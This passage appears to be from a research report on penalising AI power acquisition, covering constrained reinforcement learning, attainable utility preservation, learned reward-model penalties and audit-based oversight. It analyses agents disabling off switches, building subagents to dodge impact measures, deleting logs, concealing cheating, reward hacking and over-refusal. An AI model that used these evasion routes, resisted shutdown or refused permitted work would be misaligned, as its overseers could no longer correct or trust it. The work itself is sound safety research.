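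More recent results are similar. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared their method with ten others on seven tasks, again with a limit of zero. They measured how many episodes had no violations, and a "safe reward" that counts an episode's reward as zero if any violation occurred. The table shows two of the harder tasks.

| Method | Car driving to goals: violation-free episodes | Safe reward | Point robot pushing a box: violation-free episodes | Safe reward |
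|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 45% | 1.2 | 59% | −0.29 |
| TRPO-Lag | 75% | 0.23 | 78% | −0.49 |
| RCPO | 77% | 0.21 | 84% | −0.48 |
| CPPO-PID | 69% | −0.59 | 79% | −2.7 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 | 79% | 0.33 |

On this driving task, PPO-Lag earned a reasonable reward but broke the rules in more than half of its episodes. The other three multiplier methods were safer but achieved very little. Wagner and colleagues explain that costs can't be negative, so with a limit of zero the simple rule can only raise the multiplier. If the multiplier starts low, the robot behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it rises too high, it never comes down and the robot stays too cautious to learn the task. So even a final penalty large enough to enforce the ban can produce a useless policy, because the robot has to learn the task while the penalty is in force.

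SB-TRPO requires each training update to achieve a set fraction of the largest reduction in cost available at that point, and leaves the rest of the update free to improve reward. Wagner and colleagues used a fraction of 75% throughout. At least 98% of episodes were free of violations on a circling task and two velocity tasks, but only 66% to 79% were on the four harder tasks. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on those four tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of cost signals and recommend further safeguards when such a system is used.

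Raising the limit to 15 for the other methods made the robots much less safe on the easier tasks and earned them little extra reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly suffered.

### What carries over to power acquisition

Some of these findings should apply to penalties on acquiring power. The right weight depends on the task and the scale of the reward, so developers who reuse a penalty in a new environment will probably need to retune it. Strict limits are also harder to train for than the theory suggests, so a penalty alone may not be enough to enforce a ban.

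The benchmarks make the problem easier, partly because costs are frequent and training has plenty of violations to learn from. Wagner and colleagues used 1,000 rounds of 20,000 steps, or about 20 full-length episodes per round. If an agent seized an administrator account in one episode out of 10,000, only about two such episodes would occur in all of training. The multiplier would barely move, and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from. Belouadah and colleagues also list sparse costs as a weakness of their method.

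The simulator also detects every violation. An agent that hid its acquisitions would make an adaptive multiplier fall, because the multiplier responds only to detected violations. Ji and colleagues warn that their simulation results may not transfer well to complex real-world applications, and that they left out many constraints that matter when people and machines work together.

Violations during training also matter less in a simulator. If a robot drives through a hazard before the multiplier has risen enough to deter it, the next episode starts afresh. But an agent that acquires lasting access to a real system during the same delay may keep it even after the multiplier rises.

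Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks differ most from power acquisition in what the agent gains. A robot that cuts through a hazard saves a few steps and is penalized more if it stays there. The penalty therefore works much like a holding penalty on a short-lived gain, whereas a one-off penalty on power has to outweigh a lasting gain.

A small change would make the navigation tasks more like power acquisition. Suppose the robot could break a gate once, at a cost of 1, and then use a shortcut to every later goal in the episode. With the usual limit of 25 and no other hazards, the robot could break the gate in every episode without the multiplier rising above zero. Developers would have to set the limit below 1 to deter this at all and to zero to stop it completely, and the multiplier methods do worst at a limit of zero.

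## Penalising gains in power directly

Those benchmarks specify every hazard in advance. The ways of gaining power are harder to list, because an agent might use an administrator account, a spare computer, a persuaded colleague or something nobody has thought of. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure an agent's general ability to achieve goals and to penalise changes in that ability. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the best-known method, attainable utility preservation (AUP).

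### How AUP works

The designer first supplies some auxiliary goals, each a reward function, which are used only to measure what the agent could do. They need not resemble the agent's task or anything people want, and in the original experiments they were random. For each goal i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the highest return it could get on that goal by taking action a in state s and pursuing the goal from then on.

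The agent then compares each Q_i(s, a) with Q_i(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Its reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [sum of Q_i(s, ∅)]

Dividing by the second sum turns the change into a fraction, so the penalty stays the same if the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by ten. The coefficient λ, which the designer sets by hand, determines how much the penalty counts against the task reward R.

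Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 40 and 60 if it does nothing. Creating an administrator account would raise them to 50 and 75. The total change is 25, against a do-nothing total of 100, so the penalty is 0.25λ. An action that raised one goal by 10 and lowered the other by 10 would have a penalty of 0.2λ, because the formula adds absolute changes.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, so that it also penalises avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch an agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so hiding from them counts as a large gain in ability. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. Random goals can be used to detect it because staying on helps with nearly all of them. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in a test where the agent had to avoid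 wedging a crate in a corner.

### What to compare with

A penalty on change needs a baseline state to measure the change from. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines.

With a starting-state baseline, the penalty depends on how much the world differs from its state when the agent began, so the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a test modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, most of the penalties with this baseline led the agent to take a dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, even though doing so didn't help it reach its goal any sooner.

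An inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from breaking at the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent incurred a penalty at every step while the vase stayed whole. Under most of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

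AUP's formula uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step from the agent's current state. The agent incurs a single penalty for saving the vase, at the same step as the reward, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

For power, the inaction baseline produces a holding penalty, because an agent with an administrator account differs from an inactive agent for as long as it keeps the account. The stepwise baseline produces a one-off penalty. Developers want an agent to undo its gain in power by giving up an account it has finished with, although undoing an earlier action is what makes an agent fail the vase test. Naiff and Goel (2023), in the review *Low-impact agency*, make a similar point about a robot that should close a door after opening it to fetch groceries.

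Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash. A penalty that compares the agent's actions with that crash would not penalise it for spilling coffee in the car.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, counts only losses. The reachability of a state is γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get there, and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

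max{0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state}

If the agent pushes a box into a corner where nobody can get it out, it can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so the penalty is large. The penalty is smaller if the box can be recovered. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

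Relative reachability doesn't penalise gains in power, because its formula replaces every gain with zero. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an off switch that the agent could disable. With the inaction baseline, agents with loss-only penalties disabled the switch, while agents with absolute-value penalties, which count gains as well as losses, left it alone. But absolute-value penalties also discourage changes that people would welcome. Naiff and Goel add that a very powerful agent could do great damage and still be able to reach almost any state, so a penalty on losses becomes weaker as the agent's power grows.

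### Gridworld tests and the one-step comparison

Turner and colleagues tested AUP and several variants in five small gridworlds, with a gamma of 0.996, a coefficient of 0.67 and 30 random goals. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, regardless of whether it caused the side effect it was supposed to avoid.

| Method | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet reach person |
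|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with nine-step look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without look-ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

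Only the off-switch test concerns power. Unless the agent disables the switch, the episode ends after two steps, which is too soon to reach the goal, so the best outcome is an unfinished task.

AUP without look-ahead fails this test because it compares only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. But the agent could still disable the switch after one idle step, so in Turner and colleagues' calculation waiting is worth 249. The difference is only 1, although disabling the switch preserves all of the agent's future reward. Likewise, if people plan to shut an agent down in five minutes, the agent can prevent it with almost no penalty by acting early.

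Turner and colleagues address this by having the agent look further ahead. It compares the predicted result of taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps with that of doing nothing throughout. After nine steps, the agent is on in one case and off in the other, so the penalty is large. But the look-ahead has to be longer than the delay before shutdown. If each step takes a second, nine steps are far too few for a shutdown five minutes away. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by comparing the two cases at every future step, with discounting. At a gamma of 0.99, a shutdown 300 steps away still counts for about 5% of its full weight.

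Look-ahead doesn't help if the agent can acquire the power at any time. In the running example, with the agent's own reward as the auxiliary goal, acquiring the power is worth 109.9. If the opportunity comes only once, passing it up is worth 100. The penalty is then 0.099λ, and λ has to exceed 100 to offset the gain of 9.9. If the opportunity is always there, waiting a step is worth 109.8, because the agent could acquire the power at the next step. The penalty shrinks to about 0.0009λ, so λ has to exceed about 11,000, or about 1.1 million at a gamma of 0.999. A nine-step look-ahead gives nearly the same result, because the opportunity is still there after nine idle steps.

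Such large coefficients could prevent the agent from doing ordinary work. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for finishing is λ. The net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes when λ is above 1.

### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. Damaging green patterns did not change the task reward, but the researchers counted it as a side effect.

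Values for random goals are hard to learn in a game with billions of states, so the researchers trained a small network to compress the screen into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of PPO without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
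| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty with no information about green patterns, but the useful range of the coefficient λ was narrow. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. Turner and colleagues explain that if λ is too large, the agent chooses inaction before it can adapt its behaviour. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one gave surprisingly poor results, which they could not explain.

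SafeLife also provides little evidence about power, since the agent has no off switch to disable and no lasting resources to seize. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes AUP's behaviour in the gridworlds and SafeLife as conservative and option-preserving, but an agent can behave this way without ever having faced a large reward for taking control.

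### Penalising the agent's ability to pursue its own reward

Turner himself worried that a very capable agent could gain power without changing its auxiliary values. For example, the agent might build a machine that monitors it and holds it back whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal. The agent's measured ability to achieve those goals would then stay the same while its real power grew.

In 2020 he proposed using the agent's own reward as the only auxiliary goal, on the grounds that agents usually gain power in order to earn more of that reward. The new version penalises only gains and ignores the reward earned at the current step:

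penalty = λ × max{0, V(after acting) − V(after doing nothing)} / [V(now) − Q(now, ∅)]

V is the highest return the agent could earn on its task, and Q(now, ∅) is the highest return if it first does nothing for a step. The divisor is therefore the return the agent loses by doing nothing for one step.

This divisor largely fixes the problem that arises when power is always available. Acting now rather than later adds little to the return, but wasting a step also loses little, so the ratio of the two stays close to 1. In the running example, the gain is 0.1 and the divisor is 0.099, and the break-even coefficient falls from about 11,000 to about 9.8. It still rises with the horizon, reaching about 99.8 at a gamma of 0.999, because the penalty stays near λ while the value of the power grows.

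Turner tested the new version in the off-switch gridworld. The agent disabled the switch at any coefficient λ up to 1 with the older form, without look-ahead, but only up to 0.125 with the newer one. Under the older form, disabling the switch had almost no penalty and finishing had a penalty of about λ, so the plan's reward exceeded its penalty until λ reached 1. Under the newer form, finishing had no penalty, but the agent was penalised on the way to the goal. Eight steps with a penalty of λ each would be enough to produce the 0.125 threshold.

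Much of the improvement may therefore come from penalising ordinary progress. Every step towards a goal makes the agent better able to reach it, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from gaining power. Critics asked what it could mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner compared this to working under an instruction to make many paperclips this month without increasing the factory's production capacity. The critics replied that a factory manager can make sense of this instruction because it names what the manager may not do, and that even then it is unclear whether repairing a broken machine is allowed.

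Some disasters also require no gain in power. If an agent earns its reward by designing new viruses, reading biology textbooks makes it better at earning that reward, but letting a virus escape does not. The new version would therefore penalise the agent for reading the textbooks but not for letting a virus escape.

### Armstrong's subagent

Every version of AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent could get around this by building a subagent, a second machine that pursues the same goal. The subagent can become very powerful while keeping the original agent weak, so the original agent's measured ability hardly changes. In an appendix on how the subagent could gain power, he notes that it would have many ways to fix the original agent's expected rewards and so keep the penalty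 very low.

According to Naiff and Goel, this requires the subagent to be outside the agent's control once it starts to act, since otherwise its abilities count as the agent's own. Building it must not incur a large penalty. The subagent could also be a person whom the agent persuades to act for it.

Turner replied that if the penalty uses the agent's own reward, it isn't clear why the agent would build the subagent, which could cancel the penalty only by keeping the agent from becoming better at earning that reward. Armstrong answered that the agent could program the subagent to start earning the reward at the same time whether it is ready on schedule or one step late. If it is ready on schedule, it first restrains the agent for one step, and if it is late, it starts earning at once. Continuing to build and pausing for a step therefore have the same value throughout construction, so the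 penalty for building is zero.

Turner largely accepted the diagnosis that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can manipulate any measure of what it could do. He still hoped for a better design, since researchers had fixed earlier flaws in AUP. The objection seems strongest for highly capable agents. A penalty could still deter an agent that can create an administrator account but can't build an independent copy of itself.

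### When no coefficient gives a useful plan

Developers could start with a coefficient so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Naiff and Goel object that there may be no coefficient at which the agent is both useful and safe, in which case lowering the coefficient would take the agent straight from inaction to harm.

Suppose an agent has a modest plan with a reward of 5 and a measured gain in power of 1, and a harmful plan with a reward of 100 and a gain of 10. If the penalty coefficient λ is below 10, the harmful plan scores highest, and if λ is above 10, both plans score below zero and the agent does nothing, so the modest plan is never best. If the modest plan's gain in power were 0.2, it would be best for any λ between about 9.7 and 25. In general, a value of λ can make the modest plan best only if that plan earns at least as much reward per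 unit of measured power gain as the harmful one.

Turner answered that the method is safe if catastrophic plans have, say, ten times the penalty of the most impactful reasonable plan. That is enough if the harmful plan earns at most ten times as much reward, but in the first example it earns twenty times as much. A long horizon makes such ratios more likely when power keeps yielding reward, unless the modest plan already earns close to the maximum possible reward.

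The off-switch test can't settle this, because the agent could only finish its task by disabling the switch. Critics proposed a test in which the agent could do a small task modestly, do it while taking over the world, or do nothing.

### Adjusting the coefficient during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's comparison with a baseline action but let experience set the coefficient. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, chooses among candidate actions while a system is in use and doesn't retrain it. A main agent gives each action a utility score U, and several overseers, which can be weaker models, give it scores q_i. The system picks the action with the highest value of

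U(s, a) − λ × [sum of |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|]

Here a₀ is a safe default, such as doing nothing. After each action the system updates the coefficient:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm developers will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. The coefficient therefore rises after harm and falls after harmless steps, like the adaptive multipliers used in safe reinforcement learning.

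Overman and Bayati also give a value of λ high enough to prevent all harm. Let B be the largest utility advantage that any action has over the default, and κ the smallest penalty on any harmful action before multiplying by λ. A harmful action can then beat the default by at most B − λκ, so λ = B/κ is sufficient if ties go to the default. If B is 10 and κ is 2, λ = 5 is sufficient. If the overseers are unreliable and their errors add up to at most 0.5, κ could fall by twice that, to 1, and the sufficient λ would rise to 10.

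They tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the utility of each action from 0 to 10, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the action with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as losses. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

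| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% did not reduce reward, while in *Pendragon Rising* a target of 10% reduced it by about a quarter. The average peak value of λ was between 0.49 and 0.89. However, Sonnet 4.5 also identified the violations, so the results depend on its judgement.

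A separate gridworld experiment compared the adaptive coefficient with a fixed AUP coefficient. The agent had to cross a grid without harming wildlife, which was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. It caused harm on about 23% of steps under both methods, but earned a reward of 70 with the adaptive coefficient and 62 with the fixed one. The fixed coefficient made the agent wait in winter, when there was little wildlife to avoid.

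In the MACHIAVELLI tests, B could not exceed 10 because the utility scores had a maximum. If U were a long-run return, B would grow with the horizon. In the running example, with a single opportunity to acquire the power, B equals the break-even one-off penalty, which is 9.9 when gamma is 0.99 and 99.9 when gamma is 0.999. κ does not grow with B, because the overseers' scores have a fixed scale. If κ is 2, this change in gamma raises the sufficient coefficient from 4.95 to 49.95.

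A higher sufficient coefficient also means more harm before the system reaches it. Suppose an agent meets a series of such opportunities, with λ starting at 0 and η and α at 0.1. Each acquisition raises λ by 0.09, so the agent acquires power 55 times before it first holds back at a gamma of 0.99, and 555 times at 0.999. A single acquisition of lasting power could be enough to end human control, though that many white lies in a game might be tolerable. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring individual actions as well. Developers could start λ at B/κ and set the target rate to zero so that λ never falls, but they would have to know in advance how much the power is worth to the agent.

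## Penalties learned from human feedback

People can often recognise an unwelcome gain in power that no formula describes. A reviewer who reads the log will probably object to an unneeded administrator account, regardless of how the account affects the agent's auxiliary values. A reward model trained on such objections can provide a penalty.

### From judgements to scores

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train the reward model to give each response a score R, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

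P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = R(A) − R(B)

If two responses have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to pick either. If the scores differ by 1, they pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if the scores differ by 3, they pick it 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A reward model can therefore rank two responses without showing whether the better one is acceptable. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by training a second network, called a cost model. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two often conflict. For example, a detailed guide to becoming a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but also more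 harmful. The annotators also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. These labels pushed the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it, making zero the threshold for safety.

Training then maximised average helpfulness, using an adaptive multiplier like those in the robot benchmarks to enforce a limit on average cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a condition on every response, but replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. With an average limit of zero, three responses with a cost of −2 can offset one with a cost of 6.

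After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small language model, the share of its responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and its helpfulness improved. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the penalty, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive multiplier. A learned penalty can therefore change what a language model does, but each episode here was a single response, so a harmful response brought no benefit at later steps for the penalty to outweigh.

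Later methods mostly change how training enforces the limit. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, train for helpfulness first and then safety, and prove that the ideal result is the same as training for both at once. The bound on the multiplier from constrained MDPs applies here too, and the safe policy it requires is easy to find because a language model can refuse. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that replaces the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee and another that needs only supervised learning. Its own method applies the trade-off while the model writes, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

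*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the original method to images, divides both the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ. This keeps the updates a manageable size, but if the multiplier λ reaches 99, the task reward has only 1% of the total weight, leaving the agent little signal for learning its task.

### The range of learned scores

A score gap learned from comparisons measures how reliably people reject something, not how bad it is. Suppose annotators compare honest work with a clear violation, such as disabling an off switch, and pick the violation by mistake once in 1,000 comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(999), or about 6.9. If one unit of score counts as much as one unit of task reward, a penalty of 6.9 is too small to offset the 9.9 that acquiring power is worth in the running example. For a gap of 9.9, annotators would have to err only once in about 20,000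 comparisons. At a gamma of 0.999, the penalty must exceed 99.9, which would require an error rate of about one in 10⁴³.

Annotators might reject a rude reply as reliably as a disabled off switch, and both would then get the same penalty. Many real judgements also have error rates far above one in 1,000. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about safety 66.5% of the time. If every case were equally hard, each annotator would be right about 79% of the time, and the gap would be only 1.3.

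Intermediate examples can extend the scale. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to D 95% of the time, each gap is about 2.9, and the gap between A and D is about 8.8. Developers could use a longer series of examples, from harmless actions to a takeover. The total gap would then depend on how many examples they included, so they would still have to decide how large the penalty should be.

They could also multiply the scores by a constant, but this would magnify the errors too. Raising a gap of 6.9 above 99.9 requires multiplying by about 14.5, which turns an error of 0.1 in the score of an honest action into an error of 1.45, more than the whole task reward for the step. Random errors slow learning but average out over time, while systematic errors persist because training steers the agent towards whatever the model wrongly scores well.

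### Missed violations and false alarms

If reviewers notice an acquisition only one time in ten, the one-off penalty in the running example must exceed 9.9/0.1 = 99, or 999 at a gamma of 0.999. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, connect this to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of law enforcement, in which inspectors can check rarely if the sanction is large enough. Sanctions on people are limited by what they can pay, but a developer can write a penalty of any size into an agent's objective, so a low detection rate alone need not make the penalty ineffective.

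But when penalties are large, even rare false alarms can remove most of the reward for honest work. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of honest steps, a penalty of 99 lowers the average reward for honest work from 1 to 0.01 per step. An agent that refuses to work can then do better if refusals earn slightly more than 0.01 per step and are never flagged. Wachi and colleagues report that Safe RLHF often produces "exaggerated safety behaviors", meaning harmless but unhelpful responses.

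The penalty has to be larger than 99 because the agent risks a false alarm even when it doesn't acquire the power. Acquiring the power raises the chance of a penalty at that step by 9 percentage points, from 1% to 10%, so the break-even penalty is 9.9/0.09 = 110. At that level, false alarms reduce the average reward by 1.1 per step, which makes the net reward for honest work negative. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a similar condition for agents that cheat on tasks. If concealed cheating would otherwise be worthwhile for the agent, a penalty can remove it only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour.

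Better detectors make the calculation considerably more favourable. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a detector to recognise lies from a language model's internal activity. At one threshold, it caught about 68% of lies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of true answers. At a looser one, it caught about 91% and wrongly flagged 1%. The table applies these rates to the running example, assuming the detector could recognise acquisitions of power as well as it recognises lies.

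| Acquisitions detected | Honest steps flagged | Break-even penalty, gamma 0.99 | False-alarm cost per step | Break-even penalty, gamma 0.999 | False-alarm cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 110 | 1.10 | 1,110 | 11.1 |
| 68% | 0.1% | 14.6 | 0.015 | 147 | 0.15 |
| 91% | 1% | 11.0 | 0.11 | 111 | 1.11 |

Honest work remains worthwhile under both thresholds when gamma is 0.99, but at 0.999 the looser threshold cancels the task reward, even though it catches more violations. False alarms therefore matter more as the horizon grows. The detector looked for answers that contradicted facts in the prompt, which is probably easier than detecting power acquisition in a long log.

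### Violations that nobody recognises

Reviewers can penalise only what they see and recognise. A larger penalty can make up for a low detection rate, but not for a method that reviewers never recognise. Suppose an agent has 20 ways to acquire the same power, and reviewers always recognise 19 of them but never recognise the other one. An audit that tries each way once would find 95% detection, which suggests that a penalty of 10.5 is enough. But the agent can use the unrecognised method and keep the full 9.9, even if the penalty is a million.

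Such a gap can arise when an annotator checks a list of harm categories and overlooks a harm that isn't on it. A reviewer who sees one response at a time may also approve a series of small permission requests that together give the agent control of a system. Hochberg points out that several agents can divide a harmful plan into actions that look harmless separately, so a monitor that checks each agent alone may miss it.

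### Discovering the power later

In all these calculations, reviewers have only one chance to catch the agent, when it acquires the power. That is too pessimistic if the power leaves traces. An administrator account, for example, remains in the system, where an audit can find it weeks later and an engineer can delete it.

Suppose reviewers discover and remove the power with a probability of 5% at each later step. The agent still has it after t steps with probability 0.95ᵗ, so the expected gain is:

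gain = 0.1 × 0.95γ/(1 − 0.95γ)

With gamma at 0.99, oversight reduces the gain from 9.9 to about 1.6. The horizon also matters much less, because discovery limits the power to about 20 steps on average, however far ahead the agent plans. At a gamma of 0.999, the gain is still below 1.9, compared with 99.9 without oversight.

The effect is even larger for power that grows. In the earlier example, an advantage that started at 0.1 and grew by 1% per step was worth 990. A 5% chance of removal at each step reduces that to about 1.9. At a gamma of 0.99, it also raises the growth rate at which the total becomes infinite from 1.01% to about 6.3% per step.

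Developers can also apply the penalty when they discover the power. At each step, an agent that still has the power then has a 95% chance of gaining another 0.1 and a 5% chance of incurring the penalty. The expected gain equals the expected penalty when the penalty is 0.095/0.05 = 1.9, and as with a holding penalty, this doesn't depend on gamma. A penalty of 3 would leave some margin, and false alarms on 1% of honest steps would reduce the expected reward by only 0.03 per step. Continued auditing therefore makes the required penalty much smaller than it would otherwise be.

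Removal has to last, however. If the agent can take the power back immediately, removal without a penalty reduces the gain only from 9.9 to about 9.4. The agent also must not be able to use its new power to avoid discovery. An agent that uses its administrator account to delete logs might reduce the discovery rate from 5% to 0.1%. The gain would then rise back to 9.0, and the break-even penalty on discovery would rise from 1.9 to 99.9.

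Gans and Holden reach a similar conclusion with a more general model. Rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. If the agent can erase the evidence, developers have to reduce what it gains from a violation or make the evidence harder to conceal.

Some companies already monitor their agents continuously. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal use that begins with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by automated reviewers and investigators, and then a human response. Such a system can limit how long an agent keeps power even if its findings are never used as a penalty in training.

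### When the score rises and quality falls

Detection and error rates can also change during training, because training rewards the agent for finding the reward model's mistakes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models to counsel patients and write short stories. A reward model based on human preferences scored the responses in each task, and separate benchmarks not used in training checked their quality.

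The reward models' scores kept rising while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. On the counselling benchmark (scored from 1 to 6), quality peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training. On the writing benchmark (scored from 0 to 100), quality fell from 58.9 to 56.0. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

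Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model. They retrained it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that targeted the bad habits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The new training run failed in the same way, though the habits were mostly different. This suggests that high accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a penalty on power will hold up once an agent trains against it.

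### Penalties written during training

Their own method, Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty at a time, written as a short description. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

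reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

If none of the responses checked at a step triggers a penalty, the method removes it from the list.

Dynalize found 20 habits in counselling, including asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words at length. Late in training, the counselling benchmark score averaged 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them, and the writing score averaged 60.8 with them and 56.0 without. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the result, but two other judges rescored the same conversations and found improvements at least as large.

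This makes Dynalize a promising answer to the coverage problem, since nobody has to list the violations in advance. But it works best for frequent habits, and power acquisition may be rare. In a training run of 102,400 responses (200 steps of 512), the penalty writer read about 1,280. If one response in 10,000 acquired power, the run would contain about ten such responses, and the penalty writer would have a 12% chance of reading at least one. Reading one would not be enough, because the method requires evidence from at least two groups of responses. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prevent a behaviour that has not yet appeared.

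The rule for removing penalties also works better for bad writing habits than for power acquisition. A penalty that deters every acquisition triggers no alarms, so the method would remove it. If the agent tried again, it could acquire power without a penalty until the penalty writer noticed. Developers could avoid this by keeping some penalties permanently.

### Penalties that teach concealment

An agent can also avoid a penalty by hiding the violation. In the running example, suppose reviewers notice 90% of open acquisitions but only 10% of concealed ones, and concealment reduces the agent's return by 1. With a penalty of 20, open acquisition has an expected return of 9.9 − 18 = −8.1 relative to leaving the power alone, while concealed acquisition still has an expected return of 9.9 − 1 − 2 = 6.9. Any penalty between 1.25 and 89 makes concealed acquisition the agent's best option, so the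 penalty changes how the agent acquires power without preventing it.

Hochberg's model generalises this to training. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly or report that a task is impossible, and training gradually makes the more rewarding choices more common. A penalty restores honest work on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve. On tasks it expects to fail, honest work earns little reward, so secret cheating takes over if concealment reduces the reward by less than the penalty it avoids. Raising the penalty increases secret cheating's advantage over open cheating. In Hochberg's main example, with a monitor that never flags honest work, secret cheating on impossible tasks remains worthwhile until the penalty exceeds 8.7 times the task reward.

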